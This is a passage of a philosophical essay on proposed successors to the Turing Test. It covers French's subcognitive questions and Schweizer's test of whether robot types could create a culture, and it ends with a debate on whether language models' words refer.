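The sociologist Harry Collins thought that one well-chosen narrow test could be enough. According to Saygin and colleagues, he proposed in 1997 that a machine should correct passages of faulty English it had not seen before. The judge tries to write passages that any competent speaker could easily correct, and the machine passes if its corrections are indistinguishable from a person's. People make up for a computer's mistakes in conversation far better than it makes up for theirs. Collins believed that this imbalance would disappear only when machines could learn from their surroundings as people do. He called this the deep problem of AI and thought the rest would be "research and development", so he saw no need for anything as elaborate as T3.

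Language models now routinely correct faulty English, and they could very likely be made to do it much as a person does. They learned this mostly from text, not from growing up among people. Collins's test is a good test of editing, but he was probably wrong about what a machine would need to pass it.

### Seagulls and rocks

The psychologist Robert French argued that even T2 is too hard. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't agree on what flying is. A pebble moves through the air, a balloon stays up and a penguin has wings, but none of them flies. So the philosophers devise a test. They watch a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. They say that failing proves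 nothing. Pebbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thinks Turing likewise gave us a test for thinking like a human being.

Ten years later, French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added the example of an imaginary committee of sports professors who certify people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics worry that someone might lift it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Lifting either rock would be enough to show that someone is strong, but nobody can lift even the lighter one, so the test never certifies anyone. French thinks Harnad and Schweizer have made the same mistake as the committee, by making a test harder when no machine could pass it anyway.

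The rock is a less fair comparison than the seagull, because people pass the Turing Test all the time. Both stories also assume that we want a test for flight or strength in general. An engineer who wants to know how seagulls fly could hardly do better than the seagull test. Harnad wants to explain how people do what they do, so a test that only humanlike machines can pass is not too narrow for his purpose. French's complaint applies when T3 is used to find out which things have minds.

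### Questions that depend on a human life

French thinks that no machine could pass T2 because an interrogator can ask what he calls subcognitive questions. These draw on the mostly unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. Before the test, the interrogator asks the questions of a sample of people from the same culture as the human candidate. She then asks both candidates the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

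One version uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread" than just after seeing "dog" or a nonsense word. The interrogator measures these differences in her sample and then gives both candidates the same task. A machine could easily delay its answers, but it would have to know by how much for every pair of words she might choose. French thought that living as people do was almost the only way to acquire the right strengths of association.

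In another version, the interrogator asks for ratings of invented words. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, because it calls up words like "ugly", "blob" and "bog", but it is a good name for air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear, since it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", but it would be a terrible name for a glamorous film star. No dictionary lists these words, and the interrogator can always invent more. She can also ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or radios as musical instruments. French argues that nobody could ban such questions as unfair, because any sufficiently broad conversation relies on the same associations.

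In 2000 French added questions that reveal what kind of body the candidate has. One is what happens when you press your palms together, fold down your middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingertips in turn. The ring fingers won't separate. Another is whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on your head or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone he asked chose the foot. A machine without hands, a mouth or feet would have to work out the answers some other way.

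French concludes that only something with a humanlike body and history could pass T2. If so, removing the screen between judge and candidate, as T3 does, is unnecessary, because the judge can already find out what is behind it by asking questions. French grants that people from other cultures and people with disabilities would also fail, but he doesn't see this as a problem because he thinks failure proves nothing.

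Harnad cites French's 1990 paper in support of T3, as evidence that written conversation draws on robotic abilities. French draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argues that if conversation requires a body, a conversation is enough to test for one, which is half of the dilemma Hauser posed for Harnad. French also makes T3 sound harder than it is when he says that a machine would fail at once if it did not look human, since Harnad excludes appearance from the test.

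### Whether text can supply the associations

The shared premise may be false. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) replied that a computer without a body could answer French's questions from statistics about a very large collection of text. His program judged how well two words went together by how often they occurred together.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested this by asking what lawyers are like. People rated lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, and least like telephones, kangaroos and birds. The program rated them most like children, followed by computers, cats and telephones, and put slimeballs and bastards near the bottom. The result shows that things people often mention together need not be alike.

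This result counts against Turney's program but is little evidence about language models, which learn from whole sentences. French had partly changed his view by the time he wrote *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012). He thought that enough data, properly analysed, would let a computer answer questions about people's feelings and reactions that would have been hopeless a decade earlier. He still expected questions about the body to expose any machine for the foreseeable future.

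Language models have since passed the standard three-party test. French's interrogator, an extreme case of Rapaport's incredulous judge, has a list of questions with the average human answers, but the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's studies did not. The passes therefore show that models have absorbed many of the associations that ordinary conversation depends on, but not that they would pass a test that used French's method. His own examples are no longer much use for finding out, because a model may have been trained on his papers. A fair trial would need new invented words, new bodily experiments and a new sample of people.

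It would also need a better scoring rule. French assumes the human candidate's ratings will be closer to the average than the machine's, but individual people have odd opinions, and a machine that has learned from millions of writers may not have them. The ratings below are invented.

| Question, rated from 0 to 10 | Average of people polled | Human candidate | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purses as weapons | 5 | 8 | 5 |
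| Pine boughs as mattresses | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Banana splits as medicine | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Jackets as blankets | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Total distance from the average | | 9 | 2 |

An interrogator who follows French's rule would judge the machine to be the human. If the interrogator instead became suspicious of any candidate whose answers were too average, the machine could add some eccentric ones.

Whether T3 is redundant therefore depends on whether text can supply these associations. Schweizer's test is not redundant either way, because even perfect answers would show only that a candidate had absorbed our culture, not that its kind could have created one. French's other complaint, that the Turing Test is already too hard to be worth making harder, would still apply to Schweizer's test.

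### Whether imitation is the right aim

The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought AI researchers should not try to imitate people in the first place. In a 1995 paper that Saygin and colleagues describe, Hayes and Ford wrote that it was time to move the Turing Test "from textbooks to the history books". They compared imitating people to early attempts to build flying machines by copying birds, and said AI should produce things that are useful to people, whether or not they work as people do.

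Even if passing the test is sufficient but not necessary, researchers can still all make it their goal, so the complaint stands. Ray (1996) makes this point in *Forget the Turing Test*. He expects a real machine intelligence to be more alien than a creature from another planet, so nobody would mistake it for a person. It might be spread across the internet, sense the flow of data directly and enjoy searching a terabyte of text for foolish predictions.

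French came to a similar view in 2012. He imagined a computer that admits to being one, asks people not to bother it with questions about falling off bicycles, and is happy to discuss romantic poetry instead. Language models are rather like this. They converse well, but in Jones and Bergen's studies GPT-4.5 was much less likely to pass for a person when it wasn't instructed to play one. French also suggested that programs try to prove new theorems worth publishing, which AI systems now do.

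This has proved to be good advice for engineers, but it is less relevant to Harnad, who wants to understand human minds rather than build useful machines. He is in the position of an ornithologist, who still has to explain how birds fly even though aircraft designers could stop copying birds once they understood lift.

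## Schweizer's argument for testing kinds instead of individuals

T2 and T3 both examine one machine at a time. Schweizer thinks that when we judge a person, we also rely on our knowledge that human beings created the languages and practices each of us uses. He wants to apply the same standard to machines by testing what robots of a given kind could create together.

Schweizer puts the distinction between kinds and individuals in terms of types and tokens. The word "robot" contains two tokens of one type, the letter "o". Similarly, an individual robot is a token, and the kind of cognitive system it belongs to is a type.

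### The 1998 argument

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Schweizer objects that T3 tests only particular tokens, and does so in a context of intelligent behaviour that a different type created. Saygin and colleagues describe his reasoning more fully, and he returned to it in 2012. Pieced together from these three accounts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour is evidence of intelligence, not its definition.
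2. How much an individual's behaviour tells us depends on what we know about its type.
3. We know the human type from a long historical record, which includes the creation of languages and of games such as chess.
4. A robot belongs to a new type that has no such record.
5. Passing T2 or T3 does not supply one, because the robot performs within a linguistic culture that the human type made.
6. So we must first find out whether the robot's type could produce a linguistic culture of its own.
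7. Only if it could may we judge individual robots by T3 or T2.

The sixth step requires the Truly Total Turing Test. To pass it, robots as a type must be able to develop languages and invent chess, or something comparable, not just converse in a language or play chess. In 2012 Schweizer added that they would have to start from the same primitive surroundings as our ancestors did before they had language. Once the type has passed, individual robots only have to pass the easier tests.

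The Truly Total Turing Test does not belong on a single scale of difficulty with T2 and T3, because passing it does not guarantee passing them, or the reverse. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) misleadingly suggests such a scale by listing Schweizer's proposal among the "even more demanding versions" of Turing's test, as does French's comparison of it to a heavier rock. Schweizer gives the example of Martians who have developed their own language and culture on Mars. Their type has passed the Truly Total Turing Test without meeting a human being, but a Martian who knew no human language would fail T2 at the first question. Conversely, a robot might pass T3 even though its type could never have created a culture.

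Schweizer thinks the example also explains why intelligent aliens in science fiction, whatever their chemistry, seem more convincing than robots. The aliens developed their culture themselves, whereas engineers designed the robots to fit into ours.

### How much a type's record adds

Harnad argues from parity that if a candidate passes T3, "we have no basis for doubting it has a mind". Schweizer's second premise provides such a basis. He can deny that he is holding robots to a stricter standard than people because, in his view, the standard we use for people already includes background knowledge, which is so familiar that we don't notice using it.

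The premise is right as a general claim about evidence. Suppose an intelligent candidate is ten times as likely to pass T3 as an unintelligent one. If a type's record has already made us 99 per cent confident that its members are intelligent, a pass raises our confidence to 99.9 per cent. If we know nothing about the type and start at 10 per cent, the same pass raises it only to about 53 per cent.

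The fifth premise raises a separate doubt about the test itself. Schweizer points out that the robot's designers know in advance what culture it will have to fit into, and can tailor it to that culture. The people around the robot also supply it with well-formed language that it did nothing to create. He thinks a well-designed "computational puppet" might pass under these conditions. If an intelligent candidate is only twice as likely as a puppet to pass, a pass raises our confidence that the candidate is intelligent from 10 per cent to just 18.

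But the same arithmetic shows that the seventh step is too strong. If an intelligent candidate were a thousand times as likely to pass as an unintelligent one, our confidence would rise from 10 per cent to 99, even if we knew nothing about its type. A type's record is useful evidence, but enough evidence of another sort can make up for its absence. Decades of T3 might provide it, because designers cannot foresee the slang, inventions and friendships of the next forty years. According to Saygin and colleagues, Schweizer also complained that machines can pass T2 and T3 even if they can function only in a constrained, artificial "toy world". That complaint is fair for short typed conversations but less so for T3, which takes place in the real world.

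The human record is also probably not why we trust one another. Small children treat their parents as having minds long before they learn about the history of language. Harnad suggested in 2001 that evolution gave us an ability to read the minds of our own species that leaves no room for doubt. He allowed that this ability could mislead us about other species and machines, so he agrees with Schweizer that the type matters. But he expects our confidence to grow as a machine's abilities become more like ours, and he does not ask what its type has created.

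Schweizer could reply that he is explaining what justifies our trust in other people, whatever causes it. That is the better reading of his premise, but it makes the human record only one of several possible justifications. Another is that other people have bodies and brains like ours.

### Learning a language and starting one

Schweizer's 2012 paper gives a further argument, based on how words get their meaning, and a thought experiment that doesn't depend on that argument. The thought experiment uses a dispute in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thinking works on inner symbols, which combine by rules much as words do. This would explain why anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. They doubted that neural networks could explain this ability without such symbols.

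Schweizer supposes, for the sake of argument, that they were right about people. In this scenario, engineers then design a neural network that can learn a human language and pass T3. But networks of this type could never have produced anything like a human language on their own, so each robot passes by using a system that humans built. Schweizer calls this success "parasitic" on the human type and concludes that the network's abilities are not fully equivalent to ours.

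Such a combination of abilities is conceivable. Some musicians can play any tune they hear but have never composed one. Part of the story has come true, since language models are neural networks that learned from human writing and have passed the standard three-party test. The model that passed in Finland had far less Finnish than English text to learn from. *Cultural Competence in Context* had predicted that Finnish judges would therefore be better at spotting the machine than judges in comparable American studies. The paper also argues that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation requires. Schweizer could accept that, because however competent the model is, it learned Finnish from what Finns had written, and its success doesn't show whether a society of such models could have developed a language like Finnish.

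Schweizer builds this inability into his example, so the example cannot show that any real network has it. It shows only that a system could pass T3 without being able to start a language. That possibility, like the possibility of a robot passing by luck, does little to weaken a test that gives evidence rather than proof.

It is also unclear whether his network would pass T3 as Harnad defines it. Besides repeating the language they learned, people coin nicknames, make up games with their children and find words for new gadgets. A robot that did none of this in forty years would stand out, so a robot that passes T3 must be able to add to a culture. T3 does not test whether a community of such robots could start a culture without inheriting one. This gap is real, but narrower than Schweizer's contrast between using a culture and creating one suggests.

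His chess example has a different problem. He says we can deny that a chess program is genuinely intelligent no matter how well it plays, because human players belong to the type that developed game-playing, invented chess and wrote the program that beats them, whereas the program's type can do none of these things. Many people would agree, but perhaps only because the program can do nothing except play chess. To find out whether the origin of the game matters, we would have to compare two players with equally broad abilities, only one of whom belonged to a type that could invent games. It is much less obvious that we would call only that one intelligent.

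A language model can now write the rules of a new board game on request, but Schweizer's test requires more than that. Chess is also a practice that people taught to one another, argued about and revised over centuries. To pass the test, a type would have to sustain that sort of activity without borrowing it from us.

### What counts as a type of machine

To apply the test, we need to know which robots belong to the same type. Schweizer mostly writes of types of cognitive architecture, meaning roughly the general design of a system. He cannot mean its hardware, since he thinks the Martians' chemistry is irrelevant. With today's machines there are at least four possibilities:

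| What fixes the type | Machines of the same type | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | All those with the same sort of chips | A chess program and a robot that passes T3 could use identical chips |
| Architecture | All those with the same arrangement of artificial neurons | One may have learned to converse and another only to label photographs |
| Learning rule | All those that correct their errors by the same method | Almost every modern neural network would belong to one type |
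| Trained system | Exact copies, including everything they have learned | Copies that learned from human writing already contain human culture |

The choice of what counts as the type can decide the result. Suppose engineers put a thousand copies of a language model into robot bodies and leave them on an island, where they develop a new language. If the type is the trained system, it has succeeded. But the robots already knew human languages, so Schweizer would presumably discount the result. If the engineers first erase everything the models have learned, only the architecture and the learning rule remain. The robots might then fail merely because they lack the reflexes and drives that human babies are born with.

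The closest equivalent to the human type is probably a system with everything its designers built in, before any exposure to human culture. It is hard to decide how much the designers may build in. If they supplied a ready-made grammar, much of the robots' language would still come from the human type.

A similar problem arises whenever someone judges an individual by the record of a group, because every individual belongs to many groups. Human beings are also primates, and most primate species never developed a language. We treat our own species as the relevant group partly because its members have similar bodies, brains and ways of growing up. Robots are not divided into species, and an engineer can replace one component of a robot overnight. Schweizer's argument gives no way to decide whether the result is a new type.

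Schweizer could reply with his claim that people use language through the same cognitive processes that created it. On this view, two systems belong to the same type if the same processes produce their behaviour. This principle is sensible and explains why the achievements of early humans are evidence about someone alive today. But nobody could apply it to a robot without studying how the robot works inside. Schweizer presents his test as an extension of Turing's approach, which relies on what observers can see from outside, so he would have to give up part of that approach to use this reply.

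### Children inherit their culture too

Every child learns a language that other people made, so if borrowing its culture counts against a robot, it seems to count against a child as well. Schweizer answers that the child borrows from its own type. The child has the same sort of mind as the people who created the language, and the robot may not.

This is a good answer if the issue is evidence, because what earlier people created shows what a mind like the child's can do, given company and time. More recently, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language in common developed a new one after schools first brought large numbers of them together in the late 1970s. So the ability to start a language was not limited to remote ancestors. But it took a group of children to do it, which supports Schweizer's view that a test of one individual could miss the ability.

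The answer is weaker if the question is who deserves credit for a performance. Neither a person who learned chess last week nor a robot plays any better or worse because of who invented the game. Schweizer seems to have credit in mind when he calls the robot's successes "derivative". He can defend that description only with his argument about meaning, that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on the surrounding community.

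### Whether origins matter

Harnad thinks that whether a candidate is natural or man-made has no bearing on whether it has a mind. In 2001 he wrote that robots that grew on trees would still be machines. Schweizer can agree, since his test allows an artificial type to pass. He objects to where the robot's culture came from, not to the robot being man-made.

Harnad doesn't discuss this objection or the proposal to test types in the 2001 paper. He cites Schweizer's 1998 paper there once, in his case against toy models, along with a 1961 paper by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, to support the point that a total model must also do everything the partial ones do.

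Harnad's view about origins still suggests an objection to Schweizer. Suppose the Martians taught us a branch of mathematics that no human community could have discovered. After years of study, some students can follow the proofs, find mistakes in them and solve new problems. It would be odd to deny that they understand the mathematics just because the human type could not have created it. By the same reasoning, a robot might understand English even if its type could never have created a language.

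Schweizer's best reply is that the students may understand the mathematics, but human beings would still not be the Martians' equals as mathematicians. He treats robots similarly. In 2012 he conceded that after many years among people, a robot might become a "naturalized" member of their community and use its words meaningfully. But he would call it a hybrid of human and artificial elements, and the abilities of its own type would remain untested.

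This concession does not fit the last step of the 1998 argument. Saygin and colleagues quote Schweizer as saying that T2 and T3 apply to individuals "only under the assumption that the general type is capable" of passing his own test. But if a robot can become a genuine speaker of English before anyone has tested its type, it is hard to see why judges should need that assumption.

The argument is stronger as a comparison between types. If human beings can start a linguistic culture and a type of robot cannot, that type lacks an important human ability, however well individual robots perform, and T3 might never reveal this. But it would not follow that the robots had no minds. Cats have never developed a language either, and Schweizer says that behavioural tests do not set a necessary condition for intelligence. Passing would not prove that a type had minds either. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*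 observes that the standard attacks on the Turing Test apply to any test that considers only external behaviour, and a test of a whole society would still consider only its external behaviour.

### The Cyberiad Test

John Barresi suggested testing machines as a society before Schweizer did, in his 1987 Cyberiad Test. Saygin and colleagues explain that Barresi treated intelligent machines as a species and made nature the judge. Turing's machine has to trick a person, whereas natural intelligence has to satisfy "mother nature", and behaviour counts as intelligent if a society needs it to survive. Barresi also thought Turing's test was too limited because it considers only verbal communication. In his version, a society of artificial people passes if it can continue "a socio-cultural evolution of their own without disintegration" over a very long period (he suggested several million years).

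The references recorded for Schweizer's 1998 paper include Turing, Searle and Harnad but not Barresi, so he may well have reached the idea independently. His test also differs from Barresi's Cyberiad Test in requiring machines to start a culture rather than keep one going. Robots that inherited our libraries and kept developing their contents might pass the Cyberiad Test, but they would not have shown Schweizer that their type could create a culture without us. Robots that created a language and were then destroyed would satisfy Schweizer but fail Barresi's test.

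Saygin and colleagues find Schweizer's proposal more convincing than earlier ones of this sort, and praise his use of the other-minds problem. Schweizer at least explains why creating a culture should affect our judgement of an individual, by drawing a comparison with what we know about people. Survival is a weaker guide to intelligence because it also depends on luck and surroundings. Barresi's time requirement is also severe, since it is longer than the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

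## Schweizer's argument from how words get their meaning

Schweizer calls a robot's successes derivative because the robot performs within a culture that people made. His 2012 paper supports this claim with semantic externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, history and community. He first argues that a robot could pass T3 without its words referring to anything. He then argues that even if its words did refer, the robot would get the content of its thoughts from human beings, so its mind would be only partly artificial.

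### Meanings outside the head

In 1975 Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H2O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart in everyday use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, set the story before either planet knows the chemistry, so a woman on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about the liquid. Yet "water" refers to H2O when the woman on Earth says it and to XYZ when her counterpart does. When chemists on Earth later discover that water is H2O, they learn about the substance their word already referred to, and the word's meaning doesn't change. Putnam concluded that what is in speakers' heads does not determine what their words refer to.

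What a word refers to also depends on other people. Most English speakers do not know that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and few could tell it from chalcopyrite, a yellow mineral. They can still talk about gold because they rely on experts who know the difference, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. Schweizer imagines a man called Arnold who says that by "gold" he means anything he cannot distinguish from gold, and Schweizer says that Arnold is no longer speaking English.

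The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone gives a person a name, and later speakers learn it from earlier ones in a chain that leads back to that person. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke first learns of the mathematician Peano from a sentence saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel actually proved. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel.

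In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, and accepts that he was wrong when the doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and sensations, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for painful conditions outside the joints. There he says the same words and may well be right. He doesn't have the false belief he had in the first case, that he has arthritis in his thigh, because his word stands for something else and he has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

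### The robot fresh from the factory

Schweizer takes two conditions for reference from externalism. Speakers need a history of contact with things around them, and they need to belong to a linguistic community. The community lets them refer to things they have never encountered. Schweizer has never been to Madagascar and was born long after Newton died, but as an English speaker he can talk about both. Putnam compared language to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone.

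Suppose engineers give a robot its English by installing software, huge databases and models of the world. On its first day, "all shiny and fresh off the assembly line", the robot says "water". It has never seen, touched or drunk any, and it did not learn the word by talking to anyone. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker's words refer only if the speaker has a history of contact with the world and belongs to a linguistic community.
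2. The new robot has no such history and belongs to no such community.
3. The new robot can still do everything people can do.
4. So a robot can pass T3 even though its words do not refer.

Schweizer's complaint differs from Harnad's demand for symbol grounding, which concerns what a robot can do now. The new robot could pick out the glass of water from a tray of drinks at its first attempt, but on Schweizer's account its word for water would still lack a referent because the robot lacks the necessary history.

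He thinks the robot could leave this condition, because it would acquire its own history with water on the way to becoming a naturalised member of a human community. He compares it to astronauts from Earth who crash on Twin Earth. On their first day their word "water" still means H2O, but after they have lived there long enough it plausibly means XYZ, with a grey area in between. He also allows that engineers may be unable to build a robot that passes T3 without first training it in the real world. In that case, no robot with the necessary abilities would be entirely new.

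These concessions weaken the argument considerably, because T3 has no time limit. After even a few years of testing, the robot would have washed in plenty of water and argued with its neighbours about what words mean. The third premise describes the robot's abilities on the day it leaves the factory, before anyone has had time to confirm them. If the other premises are true, those abilities are not enough for its words to refer. But that gives us little reason to doubt that its words refer once it has passed a long test.

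### A person with no past

If a new robot's words fail to refer because it has no history, the same should be true of a newly assembled person. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a person in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By chance, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman leaves, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy papers, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that the Swampman cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it does not mean what he meant by "house", because it never learnt the word. He could not see how it could have any thoughts at all.

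Many philosophers find this hard to accept about something that can hold a conversation and find its way home. Dennett thought the example too far-fetched to teach us anything. Ruth Millikan, however, had accepted a similar conclusion about an accidental double, because she thinks thoughts get their content from a history of selection, through evolution and learning. David Papineau, who holds a related view, replied that the view is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so an imaginary creature doesn't refute it, just as an imaginary liquid wouldn't refute the claim that water is H2O.

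Someone who thinks the Swampman has thoughts should not deny that a robot has them merely because the robot is new. Some of the robot's words might fail to refer, just as the Swampman's names for Davidson's friends might, but there could still be thoughts behind them. Someone who agrees with Davidson can accept Schweizer's first stage. But that stage then applies equally to a being of flesh and blood with a human brain, so the problem is not that the robot is artificial. The Swampman could presumably overcome the problem as the robot could, by living among people for a while.

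The new robot may even have a stronger case for meaning what it says than the Swampman, whose English matches ours only by coincidence. The robot says "Newton" because engineers installed a database in which people had written about Newton, so a causal chain leads from Newton to the robot's loudspeaker. Philosophers have recently debated whether such a chain is enough for reference, using language models as their example.

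### Whether a machine can inherit reference

Mandelkern and Linzen borrow another example from Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about Peano. The trail means nothing, whereas Luke's text message with the same words is a false statement. The question is whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the message. Sceptics object, as Harnad does, that a model trained on text receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings have a history, because the people who wrote them were using "Peano" to refer to Peano. A single sentence was enough for Luke to do the same. So they think the important question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and they leave it open.

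They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves and lets him exchange written messages. He gradually becomes an apparently competent user of English. They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our community and can refer to Peano. If he can also refer to apples, which he has never seen or touched, then Schweizer's first condition is too strict, and it would be enough for other members of the community to have had contact with apples. But Izzy is a human being who learnt his words by exchanging messages with people. The example suggests that text can be enough for someone who already has a mind, but it doesn't settle whether text is enough for installed software.

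The main obstacle for software is intention. Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not continued the chain. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam also assumed such intentions, so we should not make membership of a linguistic community look too easy.

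Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no such intentions and argues that their names can refer anyway. Koch explains in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that people are free to continue a naming practice or abandon it, so their intention has to determine which they are doing. Engineers build a model to use words as its training texts use them, and Koch thinks this design preserves reference just as well. But if a user asks a chatbot for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark. Something about that particular conversation must determine what "Napoleon" refers to in the story, since a general tendency to follow existing usage cannot.

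Other writers accept all or part of Koch's conclusion but not the argument for it. Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls the argument needlessly controversial. Green thinks a machine's words keep their usual meaning as long as the machine produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Koch replies that uttering something as a sentence of a particular language already requires an intention. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that its outputs can be meaningful and true. Baggio and Murphy have replied to Mandelkern and Linzen from the opposing, internalist side.

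Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most thorough case against inherited reference. If someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intention, so there is no fact about which one it means. Readers supply a meaning themselves, as they might with the ants' trail. Part of their evidence is that a model encodes the letters "bat" the same way whichever meaning the writer had in mind.

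That is true only of the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that current models then compute a separate representation for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it. Training separates the representations of "racket" when it appears near words like "tennis" and "serve" from those of "racket" meaning a noise. This removes one reason for thinking that nothing in the model could distinguish the two meanings, though it does not prove that the model intends anything.

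Stone and Stojnić also deny that words need a matching intention to be meaningful. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text a child but accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who then tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The example shows that a message can mean something its sender did not intend. It is weaker evidence that a message can have a meaning without any intention behind it, since the doctor did intend to write an English sentence. Stone and Stojnić rest that stronger claim on their broader account, in which a word's identity depends on the process that selected it and on the word's causal history.

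Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and which produces exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on ours, which they take to show that a model is not sensitive to meaning. But the two women in Putnam's story may also be alike inside, and externalists still say that their words refer to different liquids. An externalist can likewise say that the two models' words refer to different things.

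This makes the second premise of the factory argument doubtful, though it doesn't establish that a machine with installed English can refer. Schweizer assumes that if engineers install a language in a robot, the robot is cut off from the community that speaks it, but installation might be one way of passing words on. The recent debate also separates two questions that he treats together. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. A new robot might therefore utter a true sentence about water without meaning anything by it, much as a printed sign can be true without having thoughts.

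### The Frenchwoman and the Martian

A reviewer of Schweizer's paper suggested two objections, both about learning a language far from its speakers. In the first, a Frenchwoman studies English in Paris and then comes to London. She presumably understands English when she arrives, although she has never lived among English speakers. Schweizer agrees that she does, because she can translate English into French, and her French words already refer. Similarly, he says that a Martian who has studied English on Mars would understand a great deal by translating into its own language, though it might have to visit Earth to grasp things that Mars lacks. The new robot differs from both because it has no earlier language to translate into.

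But translation cannot be the whole explanation. The Frenchwoman may have read in her textbook about Tooting, a part of London for which French has no other name, and on arrival she can ask how to get there. She refers to Tooting because she got the name from people who use it for that place. A student on Twin Earth who translated our "water" by her own word for XYZ would be wrong, because what "water" refers to depends on what English speakers use it for.

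We know the Frenchwoman can mean things by words, and so can intend to follow English usage, because she already has a first language. The robot differs from her in that its capacity to mean anything is in doubt. But its lack of an earlier language does not show that it cannot form such an intention.

### Whether the robot's mind would be a hybrid

The second stage of the argument grants that the robot has lived among people long enough for its words to refer to things. In *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, Schweizer illustrates this with Robbie the Robot, whose internal processing is entirely artificial and very different from ours. Robbie lifts its leg unusually high to step over a log, and explains that it saw the log and did not want to trip. If we accept this as Robbie's reason, we are treating its words as English. By Burge's argument, the content of the belief and desire it reports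 then depends on the English-speaking community. Humans made English, so Schweizer concludes that Robbie's mind is a hybrid, with artificial processing and human content.

If Burge is right, Robbie's thoughts depend on a community, but so do everyone else's. Schweizer grants that the robot's beliefs and desires are "no more artificial than yours or mine". He replies, as he does about children, that people borrow meanings from their own kind and Robbie does not.

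Externalism does not make that difference important. Putnam's account requires experts who can identify gold, but they do not have to be human. Suppose Martian chemists settled on Earth and discovered a metal that only they could identify, and we adopted their name for it. Our thoughts about the metal would depend on Martians, but they would still be our thoughts, and hardly anyone would conclude that our minds had become partly Martian.

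Calling Robbie's mind a hybrid also suggests that whatever helps to fix the content of a thought becomes part of the thinker. The water in rivers and lakes helps to fix what people's thoughts about water refer to, but that water is not part of their minds. The English-speaking community may likewise determine what Robbie's belief is about while Robbie does all the thinking. Even if Robbie's mind is a hybrid, it is still a mind, so this stage of the argument could show at most that it is not purely artificial.

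To get from here to a test of types, Schweizer also needs the premise that it matters whether Robbie's kind could have created a culture like the one that gives its thoughts their content. He defends this premise without relying on externalism, using the example of the neural network that could learn a human language but never start one. Externalism helps explain why a culture matters to its members' thoughts, but it does not imply anything about which kind of being must have created that culture.

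The hybrid claim and the Truly Total Turing Test can give opposite results. In a footnote, Schweizer describes a "Planet of the Robots", where robots with no human language develop a linguistic culture from scratch, so their type passes his test. Suppose someone brings a newly built robot from that planet to London, where it learns English as its first language. Its thoughts would get their content from human culture, so it would be a hybrid even though its type had passed. Now suppose a robot whose type could never have started a language goes to that planet and learns to speak from the robots there. Its thoughts would get no content from human culture, so Schweizer would have to count its mind as wholly artificial, even though its type would fail the test.

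## Whether the Truly Total Turing Test could be carried out

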